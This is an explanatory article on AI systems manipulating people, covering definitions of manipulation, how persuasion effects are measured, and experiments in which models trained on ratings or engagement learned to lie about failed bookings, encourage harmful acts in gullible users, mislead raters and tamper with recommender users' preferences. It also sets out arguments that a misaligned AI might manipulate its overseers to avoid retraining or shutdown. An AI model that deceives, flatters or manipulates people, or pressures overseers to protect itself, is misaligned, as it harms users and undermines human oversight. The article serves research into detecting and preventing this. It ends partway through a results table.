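# Manipulation of people by AI systems, and the case for restricting it during development

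## What manipulation means and how its effects are measured

An AI system manipulates a person when it influences what they believe or do by bypassing or weakening their reasoning. Most research on this concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) give reasons to treat chatbots as a risk separate from manipulation by people. A chatbot can adjust its tactics to each reply, and over a long conversation it can move someone by steps too small to notice. Humans also review hardly any of these conversations.

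Suppose a user with $10,000 in savings asks a chatbot what to do with the money, and the chatbot recommends a risky technology fund. It could describe the fund's returns over ten years, its fees, the year it lost 40% of its value, and why someone who won't need the money for two decades might accept that risk. It could instead tell her that she has to decide tonight, that she loses money every hour she waits, and that people who hesitate always regret it, even though nothing about the fund makes the decision urgent. Or it could falsely claim that the government insures the fund against losses.

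All three messages are persuasion in the broad sense of any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour by communication. The message with the track record is rational persuasion, because it offers reasons and evidence that the user can inspect and reject. The urgent message is manipulation, because it works by alarming her so that she doesn't think the matter through. The false claim about insurance is deception, the kind of manipulation that instils a false belief. If the chatbot had invented a midnight deadline, the urgent message would have been deceptive as well.

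El-Sayed and colleagues use the words this way, but not everyone does. Some authors use "persuasion" only for the rational kind, and others also use it for force and threats. So a finding that an AI system is "persuasive" may mean that it argues well, or only that people changed their minds after talking to it.

Coercion is different from manipulation. If the chatbot controlled the user's bank account and threatened to freeze it unless she bought the fund, she would understand her situation but have no acceptable alternative. El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish exploitation, which means unjustly taking advantage of someone's circumstances. A nudge leaves every option open but changes how the options appear, as when an investment app lists the risky fund first or selects it by default. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether nudges manipulate. Defenders of nudges point out that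 some fund has to come first on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised in 2026) replies that a man on a packed train can't help bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

Rational persuasion and manipulation are easier to distinguish in theory than in a transcript. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body.

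### What makes an influence manipulative

Philosophers disagree about what the urgent message and the invented guarantee have in common. One influential answer is that both are covert. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how the person decides. The invented guarantee fits this definition because the user mistakes a fabrication for a fact about the fund. The urgent message fits only as long as she doesn't notice how it works. If she recognises it as sales pressure but still panics and moves her money, the influence was not hidden, so by this definition she was not manipulated.

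Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, thinks that verdict is wrong and collects cases of open manipulation. In one, taken from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She sees what he is doing, and she cancels the trip. Klenk also has an argument that doesn't depend on intuitions about cases. If manipulation has to be hidden, then whether the chatbot manipulated the user depends on whether she noticed, and a lucky guess on her part would mean that the same message, sent for the same purpose, wasn't manipulation. She would also be partly at fault for not noticing, and governments would be tempted to teach people vigilance and leave the senders alone.

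Defenders of the hidden-influence view can answer that if she saw the pressure and could not resist it, she was coerced, and if she could have resisted it, it only gave her a bad reason, which she acted on. This answer preserves the definition but implies that most guilt trips aren't manipulation. The definition is still in use. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface that warns users during a conversation, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user.

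Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulating someone means trying to put them in a faulty state of mind, one in which their beliefs, emotions or habits of attention fall short of certain standards. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. This account fits the investment case well. The invented guarantee produces a false belief, and the urgent message produces alarm out of proportion to the facts, whether or not the user sees through it. The honest track record produces neither.

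Some philosophers count an influence as manipulative when the resulting belief is in fact faulty, others only when the influencer regards it as faulty. The difference matters for chatbots. Suppose the model picked up the claim about government insurance from an unreliable web page and repeats it with nothing in its workings to mark it as false. On the second view, the chatbot has only made a mistake. Nagging is a different kind of case. A chatbot that brings up the fund every morning until the user buys it just to stop the messages need not have given her any false belief or misplaced emotion. Noggle's 2025 revision, the "Mistake Account", covers such cases by treating weakness of will as a mistake too, since a user who gives in to the pressure acts against her own better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this will convince people.

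Klenk defines manipulation by the manipulator's attitude. He argues that someone manipulates a person when they aim to get her to do, think or feel something and are indifferent to whether their method reveals to her whatever reasons she has for doing so. He first called this carelessness, but he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word made people picture someone lazy, when many manipulators scheme with great care. He now calls it the indifference view.

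The urgent message and the invented guarantee both count as manipulation on this view. Surprisingly, the honest message can count too, even though every sentence in it is true. It does so if the chatbot lists accurate returns only because they happen to sell the most units, and would have switched to panic if panic had sold better. Klenk's definition captures something the other two accounts miss, which is that the user got good reasons only because those reasons happened to work. Some readers will still take this result as a reason to reject the definition. The view is also very broad. Klenk accepts that it covers parents steering small children and perhaps coercion, and he doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition.

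Some philosophers have given up on finding a single definition of manipulation. Shlomo Cohen argues that it is a cluster of features with no sharp boundary. Barnhill suggests that in practical work it is more useful to identify the feature that makes people call something manipulation and ask whether that feature is objectionable. El-Sayed and colleagues do something similar for chatbots, sorting the ways a model can influence people into six mechanisms and ranking them by their risk of process harm, meaning the wrong that the method itself does to the person.

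| Mechanism | What a model might do | Risk of process harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Pose as a human or an expert, state falsehoods with confidence | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Stir up guilt or fear, threaten, make empty promises, make users doubt their own grip on reality (gaslighting) | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | Use a human name, talk as if it had feelings | Intermediate |
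| Trust and rapport | Flatter, mirror the user's mood, agree with users whatever the facts (sycophancy) | Intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Set a default, add a decoy option, leave out relevant facts | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Fit the message to the user's views, preferences or personality | Lower |

Personalisation ranks last because tailoring reasons to the listener is part of arguing well. A user saving for retirement should hear how the fund would affect her retirement. But personalisation also makes the worse tactics more effective, since fearmongering works best on people who are already anxious. The ranking is a matter of judgement, and El-Sayed and colleagues invite others to contest it.

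### How a chatbot could manipulate without a manipulator's mind

Most of these ideas come from dealings between people and assume that the manipulator wants something. It is far from clear whether a language model wants anything. El-Sayed and colleagues largely avoid this problem by defining manipulative output by its likely effect, as output that exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. But preventing manipulation also requires knowing where it comes from, which takes a little knowledge of how developers build a chatbot.

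Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The model learns facts and grammar from this collection, but also sales patter, guilt trips and propaganda, because the collection contains those too. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour with examples and rewards. Typically, people rate or compare the model's answers, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. Finally, a company that puts the model into a product writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't usually see.

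Manipulation can arise in several ways. In the investment case, a dishonest broker could write a system prompt that orders the chatbot to push the fund by any means, which would be ordinary human misuse of a tool. Even without such an order, if developers reward the model for sales or happy customers, training could teach it to create false urgency because doing so earns the reward. The system could also have come to pursue an aim of its own, such as gaining resources, and manipulate the user because her money would help.

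In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) propose four criteria for recognising manipulation that no designer intended: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Carroll and colleagues formalize this with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from a system's decisions, through the things those decisions affect, to the reward. If a path from decision to reward passes through the user's beliefs, the system has an incentive to control those beliefs. For the investment chatbot, the path runs from the message to the user's confidence in the fund, then to the purchase, and then to the reward. There is more room for this kind of influence when the reward depends on a long stretch of conversation than when it depends on a single reply. An incentive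 is not enough to show that a system manipulates people, because a weak or briefly trained system may never find the tactic. A system can also produce manipulative text without an incentive, since even one with random settings could write a guilt trip by chance.

Intent is meant to separate such flukes from a pattern. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They do not claim that the system has a mind, and they insist that its designers remain responsible for it. One test they discuss is to change the situation and see whether the behaviour adapts. Suppose the broker moves the reward from the risky fund to a savings account. If the system then presses people to decide tonight on the savings account, the urgency was serving the reward all along. Other definitions require knowing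 what the system expects to result from its action, which is hard to determine for a language model because its picture of the world, if it has one, is encoded in billions of numbers. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* suggests a looser standard, under which influence need only be non-accidental.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking people about this is an unreliable way to measure it, because they are often wrong about how software works and the question "did it try to influence you?" prompts some of them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies these criteria to the wording of the European law, accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

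Under the definition of harm that Carroll and colleagues discuss at most length, a system harms a person if she would have been better off overall had it not acted. Applying this definition requires an estimate of how she would have fared without the system's action. Her earlier self is not an adequate comparison, because people change without being manipulated, often for the better.

The four criteria are best read as dimensions on which definitions differ. A chatbot that has a strong incentive to sell a fund and systematically raises false alarms meets two of them, even if the user notices everything and the fund does well. Whether two are enough to call this manipulation depends on the purpose of the definition.

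### Harm in the method and harm in the result

Suppose the user believes the invented guarantee, buys the fund, and doubles her money. She has suffered no outcome harm, which is the damage done when a person ends up worse off. Many philosophers would still say that the chatbot wronged her by taking away some of her control over a decision about her own savings, which is the process harm. Now suppose she buys because of the honest track record and loses everything. She has suffered an outcome harm even though the chatbot's method was fine. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a similar case, in which sound advice about healthy eating leads someone into an eating disorder.

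The two kinds of harm call for different safeguards. Rules about outcomes, such as a ban on text that encourages self-harm, work well when everyone can recognise the bad result in advance, but less well for advice like calorie counting, which helps one person and endangers another. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that developers have neglected the method of influence, which is easier to agree on. They also argue that manipulated people tend to choose badly, so better methods would prevent some bad outcomes too.

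Process harm is a serious but not absolute consideration. Few philosophers think manipulation is never justified, and the usual counterexample is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where the bomb is. The more common position is that manipulation is always *pro tanto* wrong, meaning wrong to some extent even when other considerations outweigh it. Cohen thinks manipulation isn't even typically bad, since people often use mild forms of it to put each other at ease. His definition is unusually wide, so part of this disagreement is about what the word means.

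### How to read the measurements

Researchers measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) separately from how much its messages change people's beliefs or behaviour (efficacy). They estimate propensity by counting manipulative cues, which are identifiable tactics in a message, such as an appeal to fear or a false promise. In an invented example, 150 of a model's 1,000 replies contain at least one cue, so its propensity is 15%. Researchers measure efficacy by comparing people who talked to the model with a control group who did not. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses propensity as a stand-in for process harm and efficacy as a stand-in for outcome harm.

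Neither figure can replace the other, since a model may try guilt trips constantly and persuade nobody. Efficacy is also limited because it counts every change of mind, including those produced by good arguments. A chatbot that sold the fund solely by reporting its track record honestly could score very high.

Two ways of reporting efficacy recur in the literature, and it is easy to misread both. The odds ratio suits outcomes with two possible values, such as changing sides or not. Say that 200 people start out against buying the fund. Half of them read a leaflet, and 20 of these 100 come round to buying. The other half talk to the chatbot, and 33 of 100 come round. The odds of changing sides are the number who changed divided by the number who didn't:

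- control group: 20 / 80 = 0.25
- chatbot group: 33 / 67 ≈ 0.49
- odds ratio: 0.49 / 0.25 ≈ 1.97

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the chatbot made no difference compared with the leaflet, and a value below 1 would mean that it did worse. Here the ratio was 1.97, and the number of people who changed sides rose from 20 to 33, which is an increase of 65% rather than a near doubling. How many extra people an odds ratio represents depends on how many would have changed sides anyway. With the same ratio, a control rate of 2% rises to just under 4%, and a control rate of 50% rises to about 66%.

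The odds ratio is also subject to chance. Its standard 95% confidence interval is found by taking the natural logarithm of the ratio, adding and subtracting 1.96 × √(1/20 + 1/80 + 1/33 + 1/67), and converting back. Here the interval runs from about 1.04 to 3.75, so the data from these 200 people are compatible with almost no effect and with a very large one. With ten times as many people and the same proportions, it would narrow to between 1.61 and 2.41. The ratio measures the chatbot's advantage over the leaflet that the control group read. If that group had read nothing, the same ratio would measure the chatbot's whole effect.

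Studies of political attitudes more often report a percentage-point shift. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and researchers subtract the control group's average from the treated group's. If people who talked to the chatbot average 50 afterward and the control group averages 42, the shift is 8 points. (The 13-point gap between 20% and 33% in the earlier example is instead a difference in the share of people who changed sides.) An average shift of 8 points could mean that everybody moved a little, or that one person in ten moved by 80 points and the rest didn't move.

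Researchers need each participant's answers to convert between the average shift in opinion and the odds ratio for changing sides. If they define changing sides as crossing the midpoint of the scale, someone who moves from 48 to 52 counts, but someone who moves from 5 to 45 doesn't. A trial can therefore produce a large odds ratio from very small movements if most participants start out undecided, or a large average shift with hardly anyone changing sides if most start out strongly opposed.

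## Why training on human approval could teach a model to manipulate

Developers want a chatbot that serves people well, but they can more easily measure whether people approve of its answers. Post-training therefore makes a model more likely to do whatever earns high ratings. A user who understands the fund's fees and risks might give the investment chatbot nine out of ten, and so might a user who believes the invented government guarantee. A third user might give it nine because weeks of excited messages about big winners have made her enjoy gambling with her savings, which she used to hate. The training process receives the same number whether the chatbot informed the user, misled her or changed what she wants.

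If a model happens to mislead or change users during training, and is rewarded more for it than for serving them, training will strengthen the habit. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of AI-driven persuasion, warns that systems may persuade in practice even when nobody designed them to. Misleading people can also be an easier way to get a high rating, because any rater can report whether an explanation convinced them, but it may take an expert to find out whether it was correct.

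An invented example shows when manipulation would earn a chatbot higher ratings. Suppose a user rates each of the chatbot's turns from 0 to 1. If the chatbot always informs her, it earns 0.7 on every turn. If it always tries to keep her engaged by alarming and exciting her, it earns only 0.5 on the first turn, because she finds it pushy, but 0.9 on each later turn, because by then she is caught up in it.

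| Turns counted | Total from informing | Total from hooking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

Over *n* turns, informing earns 0.7*n* and hooking earns 0.9*n* − 0.4, so hooking earns more whenever *n* is greater than 2. The number of turns that count is the planning horizon. Many training methods use a discount factor γ instead of a sharp cut-off, weighting the next turn by γ, the one after by γ², and so on. With these ratings and an endless conversation, hooking has the higher discounted total once γ exceeds 0.5.

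The result depends on the influence lasting and continuing to raise the user's ratings. If she tired of the excitement and her later ratings settled at 0.6, informing her would score higher at every length.

### Models of systems that change their users

Researchers worked out much of the theory for recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos to show someone. These systems learn from clicks, which are a crude form of approval.

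*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender scored on how well it predicts what users will click. The designers intend it to raise its score by improving its estimates, but it can also do so by changing the users. It can change the mix of users on the site by driving away those who are hard to predict, or change what users click on by shifting their interests until their clicks are easier to predict. Auto-induced distributional shift is any change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own data. Such a shift can be harmless or good, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts. Krueger and colleagues add that the same problem can arise wherever developers train on human feedback, since a model can get better feedback by making people easier to satisfy.

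They also distinguish between an incentive that exists, one that a learner would discover with enough training, and one that the learner acts on. The toy example shows only that an incentive exists.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give a test for whether a system acts on it. Call the recommendation at time *t* A_t, the record of the user's clicks S_t, the reward R_t, and the user's actual opinions, which the system never observes, θ_t. The designers want the system to earn reward by showing articles that the user already likes:

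A_t → S_{t+1} → R_t

There is also a path through the user's opinions:

A_t → θ_{t+1} → S_{t+2} → R_{t+1}

User tampering is "learnable" if the system can raise its reward along this second path. The system "exploits" it if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on opinions.

Kasirzadeh and Evans then built a small simulation in which a system recommends 30 articles to a user, each of them left-wing, centrist or right-wing. A "strong left" user starts out clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Following research on polarisation, they assumed that articles from the opposing side make partisans more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%. The system learned a strategy with three stages. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side the user was on.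 In the second quarter it showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whose opinions it could not move, got centrist articles.

A much simpler recommender, which chose at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Tampering therefore gained the system little, but it repeatedly emerged when Kasirzadeh and Evans reran the training. Their learning algorithm provably converges towards the highest-scoring strategy, so even a small advantage could determine which strategy the system learned.

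*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) measured how much such influence harms the user. In its simulation, a user's tastes at time *t* are a list of numbers u_t, an item is a list of numbers x_t, and the item's value to the user is the product u_t · x_t. A recommender trained to maximise engagement over the whole interaction scored 7.49, while one trained to consider only the next choice scored 5.71. The researchers then scored the same recommendations by users' original tastes, using u_0 · x_t. The first recommender's score fell to −0.08, meaning its recommendations had about zero value by those tastes, and the second's fell to 1.99. The first recommender had pushed users towards tastes that were easier to serve.

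Because tastes also drift on their own, Carroll and colleagues made a second comparison, with the tastes users would have developed from seeing random items. The far-sighted recommender did worse by this standard too, at −1.09 against 2.01.

The researchers in both studies designed their simulated users to be open to influence, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which the system would act on its incentive. The results show that ordinary learning methods can find manipulation when it increases reward, but not how often it would do so with real people.

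### Would a short horizon solve the problem?

In the toy example, a developer could remove the incentive by counting only one turn. Much chatbot training already comes close to this, because raters compare single answers. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) agree in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that a short horizon helps. A model can't learn a ten-step plan if training covers only three steps, and influence that lowers reward at first may not have time to raise it later.

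The paper also proves a result in the opposite direction. Suppose a person can be in one of two states of mind, and the system can move them from the original state to the new one, but they can't go back. If the average reward per step after the move is higher than the best average the system could achieve without it, then influencing the person is the optimal strategy for any long enough horizon. In the toy example, the average is 0.9 after the move and 0.7 without it. The theorem covers only a simplified world in which each action has only one possible result, but it holds even if influencing the person lowers the reward at first, because the higher average eventually makes up for any fixed loss.

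A short horizon also has problems, because some manipulation is rewarded immediately. A clickbait headline gets the click but later costs the publisher the reader's trust, and a system that measures only clicks will miss that loss. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Likewise, the false claim about government insurance may raise the rating of the answer that contains it.

It is also hard to be sure that a system is short-sighted. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next move, so an agent that learns only from its immediate reward should never cooperate. Under ordinary training, agents behaved as expected. The researchers then trained many agents side by side and repeatedly replaced the weakest with copies of the strongest.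 In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each still learned only from its immediate reward. In a simulated news recommender, the same procedure improved predictions faster but changed users' interests more. A company would be doing something similar if it trained its chatbot one answer at a time but kept whichever version retained the most users.

### By which preferences should the influence be judged?

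Carroll and colleagues show why it is hard for a developer to fix the reward so that it counts only influence the user would welcome. A reward function is usually written R(s, a, s′), which gives the score for taking action *a* in situation *s* and ending up in situation *s′*. They replace it with R_θ(s, a, s′), where θ is everything in the person's mind that affects the score, including beliefs, moods and preferences. The system's actions can change θ, so the same person can score the same action differently at different times.

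The paper's main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. Bob scores the first at −100 and each later one at +100, so the running total goes from −100 to 0 to +100, and converting him gives a positive total from the third step on. No strategy is best by the standards of both the original and the converted Bob, because the original Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a believer, and the converted Bob always wants to see them.

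The numbers alone don't justify siding with the original Bob, as most readers will, because the same numbers could describe a teacher who makes a reluctant pupil read difficult novels until the pupil loves them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Converting Bob pays if the horizon is long enough |
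| The person at the end | Converting Bob pays at once, because his original view never counts |
| The person at the start | The system holds people to preferences they might have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help them improve on that course, and may still influence them badly |
| The person at each moment, with all influence on preferences forbidden | There may be almost nothing left for the system to do |
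| The person now, counting only the next step | Clickbait pays |
| One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every possible version of the person, none of whom may end up worse off than without the system | Often the only permitted strategy is to do nothing |

Judging a system by the person's starting preferences can leave that person unhappy, even though the system then gains nothing simply by changing those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served only his original ambition would persuade him to become a poet and to remain one, even though he was unhappy.

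They argue that standard chatbot training on human feedback resembles judging by the person at the end, because raters compare answers after reading them. If an answer flatters a rater or hides something from them, it does so before they score it. In the toy example, if the user gives a single rating after her last turn, the awkward first turn no longer lowers the rating, and hooking scores 0.9 to informing's 0.7 from the second turn on. The comparison is limited, because a model can mislead a hired rater who reads one answer but has little chance to change what the rater wants. The risk of such change is greater when developers train on long conversations and on feedback from the users themselves.

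All eight rules either reward some unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. The cases are small and constructed, and each shows only that a rule can fail, not that it fails often. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without first settling what the best help would be.

Developers could also accept an imperfect reward and correct the results by having raters mark down manipulative answers. This should work on manipulation that raters recognise. It works less well on falsehoods they believe, and if the influence has already changed what someone wants, asking them again may only confirm the change. Bob, once converted, would tell the developers that he is happy with his recommendations. Experiments that train language models on human approval can test how well correction works in practice.

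### The argument from a system's own aims

The arguments so far depend only on the system learning from rewards. The recommender that polarised its users had no aims beyond its score. A separate argument concerns systems that develop their own aims, where the people at risk of manipulation are mainly those who oversee the system.

An AI system with a lasting goal that its developers don't share would have a reason to influence what they believe, because they could retrain it, restrict it or switch it off, and any of these would get in the way of the goal. For instance, it might persuade them that an alarming test result was a bug. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an argument of this kind in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, he lists social manipulation among the skills that would help an AI take control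 of the world, because it could use the skill to escape human control and win support. He is describing a system that surpasses the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, which is a far stronger assumption than any in the reward argument.

Bostrom also assumes that great intelligence doesn't guarantee humane goals, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis. A retrospective on his work (Quillette, 2024) gives his examples of a superintelligent system that makes as many paperclips as possible or enumerates the digits of pi. The thesis is only that such goals are possible. Showing that training would produce them requires further argument.

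The most direct objection is that chatbots have no persistent goals. A model that answers one question and then starts afresh has no project for its overseers to interrupt. This is a good reason to doubt that a simple chatbot would manipulate its developers for its own ends, but a weaker reason to doubt it of systems that keep memories and pursue a task for days. Another objection is that corrective training would remove a bad goal. Defenders of the argument reply that a system which already had such a goal, and understood its situation, would have a reason to behave well until the correction stopped. That is possible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because good behaviour would no longer be evidence against it.

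In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI researcher Beth Barnes argues that AI systems might become very persuasive before they can carry out long-term plans. Persuading someone takes much less planning than trying to seize power, since a conversation lasts only minutes or hours. Developers can also collect feedback on conversations in bulk, and a model can start by imitating persuasive people. Training on customers' reactions could make systems more persuasive even if no company intended it.

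Barnes takes seriously the objection that evolution should have left no simple tricks that work on everyone, because people whom strangers could easily talk into important decisions would have fared badly. She replies that friends and partners probably influence people much more than strangers do, and that an AI companion or assistant could spend as much time with someone as a friend does. She was unsure whether to treat persuasion as a separate threat, and guessed that it was perhaps ten times smaller than the more familiar danger of AI systems with the wrong goals.

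*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post, argues that a capable system might not need to be a skilled persuader. People will have good reasons to trust a system that is usually right, and will find it hard to notice when its advice serves some other end. One reader objected that this should be called deference to competence rather than persuasion. The choice of word affects what researchers should measure. An experiment that tests how well a model argues for an unwelcome conclusion would not detect an engineer approving the model's plan without reading it because the last fifty were fine.

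## Experiments that train models to please, sell or engage

The recommender systems that learned to polarise their simulated users were much simpler than a chatbot, and could influence those users only by choosing what to show them. Since 2024, researchers have run comparable experiments on language models, which can also flatter, argue and lie. The researchers reward a model for good ratings, sales or attention, then compare it with the same model before training.

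### Rewarding a chatbot for good ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, then collected new conversations with the updated version and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

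The simulated users had four kinds of conversation:

- **Therapy:** a user described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and gave a good rating if the chatbot encouraged it.
- **Booking:** the chatbot's booking tool failed. The user couldn't see this, and tended to give a bad rating on being told.
- **Advice:** a user was wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.
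- **Politics:** a user asked a question that gave away their own opinion.

Before training, the model behaved acceptably in almost all conversations, except for some of those about advice. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use and theft, telling users that failed bookings had gone through, leaving out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and agreeing with political views however extreme. It learned to do this without being given examples, because its replies varied at random and training reinforced the ones that got better ratings.

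Williams and colleagues had designed the users to reward these replies, so the result so far mainly confirms that the training worked. They then ran a more informative experiment, repeating the therapy conversations with a mix of users. Most disliked being encouraged to harm themselves, but a minority were "gameable", meaning that harmful tactics could get a good rating from them. Each gameable user's background description hinted that the person was gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, so the model could pick up other cues.

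Targeting of this kind is hard to detect because standard test questions don't contain the cues that set off the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the scores were often no worse than before training. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

The researchers tried two remedies. They first mixed conventional safety examples into every round of training, where they made up as much as 75% of the data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations but improved scores on the public tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking. The researchers then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that scored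 harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned instead to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter could detect overt encouragement of drug use, but the therapy chatbot still learned to encourage it from borderline conversations that the filter had let through.

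Williams and colleagues also asked one of the trained therapy models to write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, and quite often proposed deceiving users for their own benefit. If the written reasoning reflects how the model arrives at its replies, this is some evidence that it plans them around their effect on the user, which is one sense of intent. The researchers are cautious about this interpretation because earlier work found that written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reaches an answer.

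### Misleading the people who check the answers

Chatbot developers have traditionally relied more on paid raters than on users for feedback. The standard way to train a chatbot on these raters' judgments, through a reward model, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for real people to catch.

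They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one based on human judgements of the same kind of task and one based on people's general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, the reward was whether the code passed two simple tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check code in a similar way. They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers and programs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had the passage in front of them and three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program.

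| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after training | People's judgements that were mistaken, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of the same task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right. In the first setting, people did worse than chance. Wen and colleagues found that the trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the checks people ran on it. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models improved at the task and, when wrong, misled people far less often.

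Later work has cast serious doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the published code and found that the reward models for the question task were never given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check it. The model being trained was given only the first 482 tokens (word fragments) of passages that averaged about 5,000. The critics estimate that 86% to 88% of the examples didn't contain enough text to determine the answer. The code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task.

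Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three settings, general chatbot preferences, with a newer model that reasoned before answering. They gave both this model and the reward model the text they needed, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In their reproduction of the original set-up, accuracy had fallen slightly as the reward rose. When they kept the newer model but removed the text, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn, but the choice of model or the prompting also contributed to the original result.

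The first author of the original study replied that human judges in earlier research had also lacked the full text. The critics answer that those judges had other help in assessing an argument, and that the paper never mentions the restriction. The critics did not repeat the human study, so its finding that people accepted more of these models' mistakes still stands. The study shows that a model learns to sound right when it has little chance of being right and its judge can't tell the difference. Raters may face that situation on very hard tasks, but the figures in the table shouldn't be taken as estimates of RLHF's usual effect.

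Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Carroll himself had co-led the experiments with users whose feedback could be gamed. The critics argue that paid raters differ from users, and that the clearest real case came from user feedback.

### Competing for customers, voters and attention

A company may care less about ratings than about whether its messages beat a competitor's. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini from written biographies, read two versions of each message and picked one. The researchers trained the models on the winning messages. In a second method, called text feedback, they also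 trained them to predict what the audience had thought of each version.

They then set each trained model against its untrained original on new products, candidates and stories, so that 50% would be a draw. GPT-4o checked every message against the source for false or misleading claims. With text feedback, the results were:

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Messages flagged, before → after |
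|---|---|---|---|
| Sales (misrepresentation) | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales (misrepresentation) | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
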